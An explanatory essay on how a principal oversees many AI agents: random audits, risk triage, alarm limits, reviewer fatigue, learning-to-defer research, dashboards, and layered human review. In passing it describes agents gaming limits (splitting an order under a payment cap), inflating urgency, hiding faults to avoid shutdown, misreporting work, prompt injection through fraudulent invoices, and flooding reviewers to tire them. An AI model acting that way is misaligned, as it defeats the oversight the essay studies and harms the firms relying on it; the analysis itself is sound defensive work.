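Leaving the selection to an AI model can make it predictable too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send a random 1% of customer requests to human review. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol chose 17, reasonably close to the target of about 10. But all 17 were among the 18 requests with identification numbers in the lowest 1% of the possible range, so a customer who could choose the number could have avoided review. The other three models rarely chose any requests. When every request came with a random number, all four models followed it almost perfectly, so ordinary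 software should make the random draw. The study tested single requests, but a list of mandates with identification numbers would present the same risk.

A principal can't assume that random checks deter AI agents, because many of the faults that matter at renewal involve no decision to break a rule. For example, the threat of inspection does nothing to correct an agent whose goal has gone out of date.

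Even when an agent knowingly oversteps its limits, random checks would deter it only if it knew about them, expected to lose something if caught, and gave weight to that loss. Ending the agent's mandate penalizes it only if it tries to stay in operation, which would also give it a reason to hide its faults from the reviewer. Developers can train a model against bad behavior that reviews uncover, but the improvement would then come from the training rather than from deterrence, and a principal who rents a model usually can't retrain it.

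Telling an agent that someone may review its work takes almost no effort and might deter faults. A principal could test this by telling only half of a group of similar agents, then reviewing both halves equally. But if 1% of agents have faults, it would take thousands of reviews to confirm even that the warning halved that rate. Until there is better evidence, a principal should choose a sample size based on what it can detect, without relying on deterrence.

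Random checks could more plausibly deter the people around the agents, such as employees who write mandates or run agents on the principal's behalf. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and deferred less to automation. They expect random audits to give research staff a similar reason to understand the AI-written work they approve.

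## Which agents should a person look at first?

Sampling powerful agents more heavily is a simple form of triage, a term from emergency medicine for deciding who gets attention first when there isn't enough for everyone. Here, the principal divides a fixed number of minutes among the agents to prevent as much harm as possible.

To decide which agents to review first, the principal needs an estimate of each agent's expected harm, which is the chance that it has a fault multiplied by the damage the fault would do. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected harm of $1,000. If finding a fault prevents all of its damage, the average harm a review prevents is the agent's expected harm multiplied by the chance that the review would find a fault if there were one.

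### Where the next minute does the most good

The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had to look for submarines in far more ocean than it could cover. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) describes how the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues turned this problem into a field of study. In Koopman's model, an object lies in one of several areas, and the searcher knows how likely each area is. A searcher who spends effort z on the right area finds the object with probability 1 − exp(−Kz), where K depends on how good the equipment is. If z is in minutes and K is 1/20, this is the running example's curve without its 5 unproductive minutes.

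The best way to search is to spend each hour where it adds most to the chance of success. Each further hour in one area adds less, until an hour in another area would add more. Iida (1984) studied a version in which each area has its own reward for a find. A principal can apply the same idea by treating each agent as an area and its expected harm as the reward.

Going hour by hour like this gives the best overall plan if returns diminish from the start, according to a result by Lawrence Stone that Richardson cites. In the running example, returns begin only after 5 minutes, so a reviewer who compared files only by the next minute's return would never open one.

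Another method in Richardson's paper avoids this problem by putting a price on time. For each agent, the reviewer picks the review length t that maximizes

h × b(t) − λ × t

where h is the agent's expected harm, b(t) is the chance that a review of t minutes finds an existing fault, and λ is the price of a minute. If the chosen lengths add up to more than 600 minutes, the price was too low and has to go up. An agent gets no time if every possible review would cost more than it averts. Richardson proves that no other plan with the same total time does better, and the proof doesn't require diminishing returns.

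### An example with 100 agents

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the reviewer with 600 minutes a week has 100 agents. Ten of them have an expected harm of 100 units each and the other 90 have 1 unit each, for a total of 1,090 units.

| Plan | Minutes per reviewed agent | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 100 equally | 6 | 53 |
| Review 10 agents picked at random | 60 | 102 |
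| Review 34 agents picked at random | about 18 | 174 |
| Review 10 agents, 5 of them dangerous | 60 | 473 |
| Review the 10 dangerous agents | 60 | 936 |

The last plan is the best possible. After an hour on a dangerous agent, one more minute still averts about 0.32 units, while a review of a low-risk agent averts less than 0.03 units per minute even at its most productive length, about 18 minutes. The reviewer would need about 1,100 minutes a week before any of the 90 low-risk agents was worth reviewing.

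Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the agents' risks could avert three times as much harm by reviewing only a third of the agents as by giving all of them equal time, because opening fewer of them wastes less time. The scores don't have to be very accurate either. If only five of the ten agents the reviewer picks are really dangerous, the plan still averts almost nine times as much harm as equal time.

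The example favors triage because its dangerous agents are a hundred times as harmful as the rest. Real fleets probably have many agents in between. If all 100 agents were equally risky, the reviewer could do no better than the 34 random reviews.

### A dangerous agent in the wrong group

The arithmetic that makes triage efficient also makes its mistakes last. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) works through Koopman's simplest case, which has two areas. If the object is unlikely enough to be in one of them, the best plan puts no search effort there. With more areas, each has a threshold below which it gets no effort. In the example with 100 agents, those with an estimated harm below about 12 units get no attention.

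Suppose an employee gives one of the 90 low-risk agents access to the payment system after the principal has scored it, raising its expected harm to 100. The principal never reviews low-risk agents, so no review will reveal that its score is out of date. Under the equal-time plan, though wasteful, the principal would have opened its file every week.

The reviewer can guard against this by keeping 60 of the 600 minutes for 20-minute reviews of three agents chosen at random from the low-risk group. The ten known dangerous agents then get 54 minutes each instead of 60, and their reviews avert about 914 units instead of 936. The random reviews usually avert only one or two units, so in most weeks this plan averts about 20 fewer units in total.

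It takes 30 weeks on average to draw the misfiled agent, and by then the reserve has reduced the harm averted by about 620 units. Even if the reviewer misses the fault, they will probably see from the file that the agent can make payments and belongs in the other group. From then on, the plan averts about 44 more units a week than it would have without the reserve, which makes up the loss in about 14 weeks. If the scores were right, the reserve reduces the harm averted by about 2%, which is a reasonable loss to accept for protection against wrong scores.

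Random draws are also the only fair test of the low scores, so the principal should keep the reserve for them even in a busy week.

The scores should also change over time. In one of Richardson's examples, the best search for a lost object starts around its most likely position and widens as more effort becomes available. Similarly, a careful review that finds nothing should lower an agent's expected harm for a while, and months without a review should raise it. A low-risk agent would then eventually cross the threshold even without a random draw. But a misfiled agent starts with the wrong score, so it might take a very long time to cross it.

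### Where risk scores come from

The damage an agent could do depends mainly on its powers and on whether anyone can undo what it does. The mandate lists the powers, but the score should reflect what the agent can do, which may be more. Foster separates capability from authority, so an agent that can delete a database isn't necessarily authorized to. The supplier agent's mandate forbids it to change bank details. If its login would let it change them anyway, the principal should score it as an agent that can redirect the firm's payments.

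Combinations of powers matter too. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step can look harmless. An agent that can read customer records and post on the company's website therefore deserves a higher score than either power alone would justify.

Reversibility is harder to judge from a list of permissions. Foster proposes that services used by agents should state which actions can be rolled back, and that agents should need stronger justification for those that can't. Until services do this, the principal has to work out which actions are reversible, and that may depend on how soon an error is found. The firm can recall a payment within an hour but perhaps not after a week, so an error reversible under daily review may be permanent under quarterly renewal.

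Novelty and drift are better indicators of how likely a fault is. A new agent has no record, and an old agent's record becomes less useful when the vendor replaces its model or the principal gives it a new tool. Drift is a change from the agent's own past behavior, such as a supplier agent suddenly paying twice as many invoices as it did last quarter. Software can measure drift for every agent with little computation.

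A comparison with last week would miss slow change, though. If an agent's payments grow by 3% a week, they will be almost 50% higher by the end of a quarter. It's better to compare the agent's current behavior with its behavior at the last renewal, when somebody last judged it. Measuring drift also won't reveal an outdated goal, since the agent's behavior stays the same. The principal can partly make up for this by raising the scores of all purchasing agents whenever the firm changes how it buys.

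An agent's own claim of urgency is the weakest basis for a score. The agent may not detect its worst fault, and an outdated goal gives it no signal that anything is urgent. Agents can also claim urgency without penalty. If the principal always answers requests marked urgent first, agents that mark every request urgent finish their work sooner, and developers who train agents on finished work may reinforce the habit.

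Other people can also influence the claim. Foster points out that an agent interprets an outside email with the same machinery as its principal's instructions. A fraudulent supplier could therefore write an invoice that leads the agent to report the payment as routine, or as too urgent to check.

A claim of urgency still contains some information, since the agent may be the first to notice that a payment has failed. The principal can let the claim raise a score but never lower one, and can track how often each agent's "urgent" requests really were urgent. A quota would also help, because an agent that can mark only one request in twenty as urgent has to choose which one matters most.

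### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with too many demands on one person's attention. An alarm there usually means that a temperature, pressure or other measurement has passed a set value and the operator must act. Such an alarm is more like an event that may require a review of an agent than a scheduled renewal of its authorization.

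According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends that each operator get an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA Interchange, the blog of an engineering society that publishes its own alarm standard, describes fewer than 6 alarms an hour as very likely acceptable, about 12 as the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 as very likely too demanding. It adds that not everyone agrees with these numbers and that they depend on the plant and on how complicated the responses are.

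Plants have far exceeded these limits. Operators at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, commonly received 300 to 400 alarms a day, more than twice the 144 they would get at a rate of one every ten minutes. Investigators counted 8,500 alarms, or about 12 a minute, in a 12-hour shift during one incident. HPOG warns in a briefing note on alarm handling that operators will quickly abandon the alarm list if they face as few as 10 alarms a minute in an emergency.

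The limits would be too high for a principal. At 6 alarms an hour, a reviewer with 10 hours a week would get 60 alarms. If each needed a 15-minute review, they would take 15 hours. A principal should still set a limit per person, but base it on how long their own reviews take.

The plants' experience with the causes of frequent alarms may be more useful than their limits. In a petrochemical plant that HPOG describes, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26%. A principal with too many events should likewise first count which agents and reporting rules produce them, because fixing one badly chosen rule may free more time than retiring ten agents.

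Standards also limit the share of alarms that can be given top priority. A table of typical targets from Emerson, which makes control systems, puts about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high. The people who configure alarms tend to overrate them. Hills compared a company's alarm records with the standards and found that the company assigned high priority five to six times as often as the limit allowed. With a limit of 5%, at least a quarter of alarms would be high priority, and an operator couldn't use the label to decide what to do first. Engineers chose these labels and had no stake in getting an operator's attention on a particular day, so labels that agents choose for themselves could be even more inflated.

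The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* argues that factors other than the number of alarms also matter, so staying within the limits isn't enough by itself. For a principal, one of these factors is what the alarms can measure, since no alarm threshold can detect that an agent's goal is outdated.

### When more escalation makes a system less safe

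The alarm standards imply that past some point, further requests for attention do harm. Turan includes this effect in a model of the guard that escalates an agent's actions to a person. The model covers approving single actions, not renewing mandates.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labeled them himself: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He chose many of them to be difficult. Fifty-four are ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 are disguised attacks. Others only look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the next build will recreate. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model gives the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard escalates every action whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

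Mistakes have very different costs:

| Correct label | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties and a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to escalate almost everything. The scores separate safe from dangerous actions so poorly that the guard must stop nearly all the safe ones to catch every dangerous one. A stronger language model improved the separation only slightly. The result also depends on the penalties, which Turan chose. If the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked were 10 instead of 50, the guard could allow more actions.

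Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one. From the 65th review on, they catch only one dangerous action in five. Raising the escalation rate now has two effects: the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through, but the reviewer lets more through.

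| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, the system is safest when the guard lets more than a quarter of the actions run without asking anyone.

This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says. He didn't fit the formula to any person, and its slope and its floor of 20% are guesses. People seem to get worse over a long run of approvals, but nobody has measured how quickly this happens when they review agents' actions. The best escalation rate would be higher for a reviewer who tired more slowly or recovered during breaks, and if the reviewer tired slowly enough, it would be best to escalate everything. The share of dangerous actions that pass is also high partly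 because the set of actions was deliberately difficult and the guard was weak.

The labels are uncertain too. To see how much reviewers would agree, Turan had a language model play three of them, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The majority matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Real reviewers might agree more or less. If a firm's own staff disagreed this much about which mandates are risky, the principal would have to decide how much risk the firm accepts before any score could be right.

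The order of the reviews matters as much as their number. If the guard escalates everything to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and the actions come in random order, the formula gives a pass rate of about 51% for dangerous actions. Turan's figure of 57% suggests that many of the dangerous actions came late in his list. If all 83 actions that weren't safe came first, about 37% would pass, which is lower than the rate at the best escalation rate in his table.

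A principal who knows the week's renewals in advance can sort them by risk, which a guard can't do because an agent proposes its actions one at a time and waits for each answer. If the reviewer starts with the riskiest renewals, each further review comes after the more important ones and can't make them worse. In Turan's formula, extra reviews then never reduce safety. In practice, fatigue might carry over to the next day, and a long run of sound mandates might make a reviewer less suspicious the following week. Still, sorting the list takes almost no effort and removes most of the reason to worry about a long one.

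Event-triggered reviews are harder to sort by risk, because the riskiest may arrive last. Someone can also deliberately flood the reviewer with routine requests to tire them before a dangerous one arrives.

### Learning when to ask a person

Turan credits the ideas in his model to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. In the basic version, the system passes a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the system to be right. This treats the expert as equally reliable all day and always available.

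*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption. Its system, FALCON, decides whether to refer a case to the expert based on the case itself and the number of cases it has already referred. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Since each referral makes the expert less reliable later, the system learns to weigh the benefit of asking now against having a fresher expert for a harder case. It also has to keep the expert's share of the work within set limits.

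On four sets of images, FALCON scored between 0.9 and 3 points higher than the best competing method. The score is roughly the average accuracy, in percent, as the share of cases the AI decides alone goes from none to all. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the methods on one fatigue pattern at a time, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed sharp and by 5 points with one who tired rapidly.

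No person took part in these tests, but Zhang and colleagues did give the simulated expert a decline reported for radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON still did best. The model also assumes every case is equally tiring. That would be a poor assumption for renewals, where reviewing a newsletter agent may take ten minutes and reviewing a purchasing agent an hour.

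A later system, described in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), estimates an expert's current reliability from whether their recent decisions were right, so it doesn't need to assume a fatigue curve. It outperformed standard methods on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, though for one task the rise and fall in accuracy came from real annotators. The system gets an expert's results only for the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it gets no evidence of whether the expert has recovered.

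Such a system would learn little from renewals. It needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, and a principal may discover that a renewal was a mistake only months later, or never.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with reviewers' limited availability. It presents DeCCaF, a system designed for teams that check fraud alerts. One model estimates how likely an application is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, keeping each analyst within their workload limit and costly errors as rare as possible. Assigning the batch together matters because a system that assigned alerts as they arrived could fill the best analyst's day with cases that anyone could have handled.

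Alves and colleagues tested this on synthetic applications for bank accounts with nine simulated analysts, in six scenarios with different costs and numbers of alerts. DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was clearly better than the other methods in five scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth. A small team that shares many mandate renewals could use the same approach, since it also knows most of the week's cases in advance. But it would first need a record of how well each reviewer judges each kind of mandate. The test used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and a person who makes twenty renewals a week would need almost three years to reach that number.

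Alves and colleagues also suggest occasionally giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases. Otherwise the best analyst might get all the hardest alerts, make more mistakes than colleagues with easy ones, and look worse than they are. The random cases would also give the system new data as people's judgement changes. A team of reviewers could get both benefits from the hour it already sets aside for random reviews of low-risk agents, as long as it also assigns those reviews to team members at random.

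## What does a dashboard of many agents show, and what does it hide?

A principal who ranks agents by risk usually needs a dashboard to see the ranking, a screen that reduces the whole fleet's work to counts, colors and short texts. Some Anthropic employees build their own dashboards, but companies can also buy one. Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, went on general sale in May 2026 (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026).

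Microsoft's guide for administrators describes an overview page that counts a company's agents, the people who used them and the hours the agents worked in the last 30 days. Other cards count requests for new agents that await approval, agents without an owner, agents with serious security risks and agents whose conversations contained errors. The approvals card lists only the three newest requests, and the guide lists no card for spending. A separate Microsoft map shows clusters of agents and lets the administrator open the details of any agent.

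The product also has a feature close to re-authorization. According to Microsoft (2026), companies can require an agent's owner to confirm periodically that the agent is still needed and safe. In May, Microsoft said that people still handled these reviews manually.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool, also built at Microsoft, for developers who run several coding agents at once. The tool's board sorts tasks into done, running and next. A model writes a one-line summary of what each agent is doing, and an agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question. The developer can then open longer notes or the raw record.

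### What the reviewer gains

A dashboard saves time because the reviewer can compare all the agents on one screen and open only the files that look unusual. Suppose the reviewer with 600 minutes a week has 100 equally risky agents and spends 20 minutes scanning a dashboard that flags 15 of them. That leaves almost 39 minutes for each flagged agent, which gives an 81% chance of finding a fault if there is one. If all 100 agents got equal time, the chance would be 5%.

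Like risk scores, flags can help even when they are rough. Even if only a fifth of the faulty agents were among the 15 flagged, the reviewer would find about as many faults as with the best random choice of agents. Faults in the other 85 stay hidden unless something on the screen reveals them.

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 of their company's developers. Each worked on one small project with it and one without, and had 20 minutes for six tasks. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and at their busiest ran about three agents at once instead of two. ParallelPilot also planned the work and kept agents from editing the same files, so the dashboard may explain only part of the improvement.

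### Averages and outliers

A dashboard can show the same average for a safe fleet of agents and a dangerous one. If two firms each run 100 agents and one agent at each firm is failing, both dashboards show 99% on track. But the failing agent at the first firm might draft a newsletter, while the one at the second pays suppliers and handles $900,000 of the $1 million that the firm's agents spend each month.

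Totals have the same weakness. If 1,000 agents each run for 40 hours a month and one of them doubles its hours, the total rises by 0.1%. A ranking can also measure the wrong thing. Agent 365 orders its list of trending agents by how many people use them. A supplier agent that nobody talks to would come near the bottom, however much money it moves.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary omits whatever its writer didn't think important. The supplier agent, for example, split a large order to stay under its payment limit. A model summarizing its work could truthfully report that the agent paid 212 invoices, all under the limit and without errors. The owner would not learn of the split unless the model had some reason to mention it.

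Some reports are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, one participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

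The second study compared different summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and whether the agent had met each one. The tasks weren't evenly spread across the summary designs, so the gap is only a rough estimate. But it is consistent with participants' own explanations, as many said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A principal who reads a sensible account of what an agent did last quarter could make the same mistake.

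### Faults that no indicator covers

A dashboard can flag only the kinds of problems its designers chose to measure. If the supplier agent's goal went out of date in February, the agent would still have an owner, a clean security record and no errors, so it wouldn't appear on any of Agent 365's warning cards. ParallelPilot raises an alert when an agent finishes, hits an error, asks a question or gets stuck, so it wouldn't flag an agent that is busy with the wrong job.

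People may trust such indicators even after a warning about their limits. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Although the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

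Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on the others. This fits the assumption that longer reviews find more errors, but part of the extra time probably went into the repair. The study looked at finished code rather than mandates, but an outdated mandate, like these errors, leaves every indicator green.

Even a correct alert may not help. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When the screen showed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

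### One click for fifty mandates

Batch approval lets a reviewer renew many mandates with one click. That is reasonable for fifty agents that share a mandate and behave alike, but for fifty different agents the click replaces fifty separate judgements. If each has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 40%. A "renew all" button shows neither number, and a principal who would accept a 1% risk for one agent may not want to accept a 40% risk for the batch.

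Companies already have a similar problem with access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm that employees still need their access to the firm's systems. Microsoft says reviewers get long lists with little context and end up "rubber-stamping" them. Microsoft sells a remedy, so it has reason to make the old process look bad, but the complaint is plausible given how people treat permission prompts.

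The remedy is a model that looks for unusual access patterns, recommends approving or denying access, and writes a justification, according to Microsoft's documentation. This gives reviewers more context, but a reviewer who accepts every recommendation has left the decision to the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see a recommendation. This would reveal the model's influence but take up much of the time that batch approval saves.

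### The shortcuts developers take

Reviewers also condense an agent's work without a dashboard, as Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews with 17 developers. All 17 used software agents professionally at least once a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Each video interview lasted about an hour and covered what the developer did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

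The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work together with the agent, occasionally watched it, and reviewed the results. They talked most about the final review, where Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful record of its work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
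- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the agents agreed, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both tend to make the same mistakes.

A dashboard gives reviewers shortcuts for judging agents' work. A progress bar shows how much of the plan is done, a green mark shows that tests passed, and rows of colors make skimming easy. Reviewers are most tempted to rely on a written recommendation when they don't know the subject. Some people resist these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

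The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not how often or how many faults they let through. Most participants also worked at well-funded companies and gave their agents small tasks. A principal judging three months of work has much more to condense and probably relies on shortcuts more. Dissanayake and colleagues measured only one of these shortcuts in their experiment, trust in passing tests.

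### Status and understanding

Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard account distinguishes three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An owner who sees that the supplier agent is running and has paid 212 invoices has reached only the first level. Understanding would mean noticing that half of the payments go to a supplier the firm is dropping. Projection would mean judging what the agent will do next quarter with a $5,000 limit, and a renewal depends most on that judgement.

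The developers who tested ParallelPilot rated several aspects of their awareness and control from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Redirected the agent successfully | 3.9 | 4.1 |

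The improvement shrinks as the statements move from status toward understanding and control. The gains in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. The ratings are participants' opinions of their own awareness. Long and colleagues didn't ask them to review the code systematically and didn't measure whether they understood it.

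The participants' comments suggest why the gains faded. Without the dashboard, some had to work out again what each agent was doing whenever they switched to it, which refreshed their memory. With the dashboard they no longer needed to, and one described this as "giving up my internal representation." The loss could be greater for renewals, since a principal may go months without looking closely at an agent.

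In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that overseeing an agent requires knowing what the system can do, observing its actions, controlling its behavior and intervening in time. A status display mainly helps with observation.

### Designs that lose less

Showing what has changed since the last renewal can shorten a review without relying on a general summary. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for batches of agent actions, which the reviewer would see as a list of differences, but nobody has tested this on renewals. For the supplier agent, the list might include new suppliers, new powers and a shift in the size of payments. It should also include changes in the firm, which can leave an agent's goal out of date. It would omit any fault that the reviewer missed last time.

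A dashboard could also show the worst case beside the average, so that "99% on track" appears next to the name of the failing agent and how much money it controls. This, too, is only a proposal, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results hint that a visible failure keeps people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden error. Those 11 cases come from only six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, it fades quickly, so the worst case should stay on the screen throughout the review.

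Grouping failing agents by shared cause would help a principal see, for example, that ten of them use the same instruction template. Microsoft's map already has filters for platform and data source, and *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display of how agents depend on one another. Neither comes with evidence that it helps reviewers find more faults.

The most demanding design would disable the batch button until the reviewer had opened some raw records. Suppose software picks three of the fifty agents at random for half-hour reviews. If all fifty share a fault, the first review has a 71% chance of revealing it. If five have unrelated faults, the three reviews together have only about a 20% chance of finding any. Small random samples like this mainly catch faults that many agents share.

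The closest test of this design is Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, which compared the agent's ordinary log with a display that linked each requirement and assumption in the summary to the matching screenshot or log passage. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log. The published averages imply that they recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. They recognized them faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but when they missed an error, they were more confident, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

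One possible reason, based on the study's materials, is that the researchers prepared the links from the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display marked it as met. Participants who followed the links were therefore checking the agent's work against evidence the agent had selected. For the supplier agent, the raw records should include the bank's list of payments, which the agent can't edit.

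## Can other people or other AIs do the reviewing?

Somebody has to open the raw records, but the principal can delegate this. Suppose a principal has 1,000 agents, each needing a half-hour renewal every week. If each reviewer handles 20 renewals a week, the principal needs 50 reviewers. If one person can supervise about 20 others, the reviewers need 3 seniors, who report to the principal, so the work occupies 54 people including the principal.

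In the running example, a half-hour review finds 71% of faults. Suppose the seniors and the principal also recognize 71% of the real problems reported to them. Of 100 faulty mandates, the reviewers notice 71, the seniors pass on 50 and the principal recognizes 36. The agents with the other 64 mandates keep working, although reviewers had noticed 35 of those faults.

### Delegating the reading or the decision

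Those 35 faults remain because the reviewers can only report what they find. If a reviewer is allowed to refuse to renew a mandate, all 71 agents stop without the principal having to hear about any of them first.

Reviewers who can refuse mandates can also stop useful agents, about 50 every week if they wrongly refuse 5% of sound mandates. But people usually notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong renewal. When the supplier agent stops, the suppliers complain and someone can appeal to a senior, while a wrong renewal may draw no complaints for months. A principal can therefore be freer in letting reviewers stop agents than in letting them extend what agents may do.

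Delegating the decision also changes the seniors' job. Each senior has about 36 minutes a week per reviewer, enough to repeat one of that reviewer's 20 reviews. If the senior picks that review at random, these repeats catch only about one more of the 100 faults. Their main use is to show which reviewers miss many faults.

### How control weakens across layers

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same multiplication to explain why firms don't grow forever. In Williamson (1967), *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, α is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In a firm with n levels, the share that survives from top to bottom is

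α^(n − 1)

If each manager has s subordinates, adding a level multiplies the workforce by s but useful output by only α × s. Pay also rises with rank, so beyond some number of levels, adding another costs more than it brings in.

Williamson's argument doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or dishonest, because messages change as people pass them on. He cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw an owl in turn, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

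This loss affects instructions passed down as well as reports passed up. Suppose the small manufacturer has grown to 1,000 agents, and the owner decides to drop a supplier. The owner tells a senior, who tells a reviewer, and only then can the reviewer see that an agent's goal is out of date. If each step preserves 90% of what the owner wants, 81% reaches the reviewer. If the reviewer then has a 71% chance of spotting the problem, about 58% of outdated goals would be caught.

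A principal can reduce the loss by giving each person fewer cases. With 10 cases each instead of 20, the 1,000 agents need 100 reviewers and 10 seniors. The number of levels stays the same, but everyone has an hour per case, which raises the running example's detection rate to 94%. With roughly twice the staff, about 82% of faults would then reach the principal instead of 36%. Giving each person many fewer than 10 cases would require another level, where messages could change again.

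In a footnote to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) discuss Calvo and Wellisz's objection to Williamson's conclusion, which is that loss of control sets no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this depends on bold extra assumptions and cite a mathematical refutation. For a principal, both sides are partly right. Surprise checks may keep reviewers from signing renewals unread, but they don't help a careful reviewer who never heard that the firm is leaving a supplier.

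Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulate how control changes over time. A superior with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets less useful answers and then knows even less. In eight of ten simulated runs, control suddenly collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions and didn't recover. This is weak evidence about real organizations, because control collapsed only after they changed the model to assume that answers get disproportionately worse as questions get worse. Still, a principal who hasn't opened an agent's file in a year could easily stop knowing what to ask about it.

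### Passing up only the exceptions

Reviewers can save the principal's time by settling routine cases themselves and passing up only the difficult ones. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) shows why this can be efficient. Because knowledge takes effort to acquire, teaching everyone to solve rare problems would be wasteful. Experts also have limited time, so most workers learn to solve the common problems and specialists handle the rest.

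The expert's time then limits the size of the organization. If reviewers pass up a share x of mandates, each of which takes the principal h hours, a principal with A hours a week can serve

N = A / (h × x)

With 10 hours a week and half an hour per case, the principal can review 20 cases. That is enough for 400 weekly renewals if reviewers escalate 5% of them, or 1,000 if they escalate 2%. At 2%, the seniors no longer have to relay cases.

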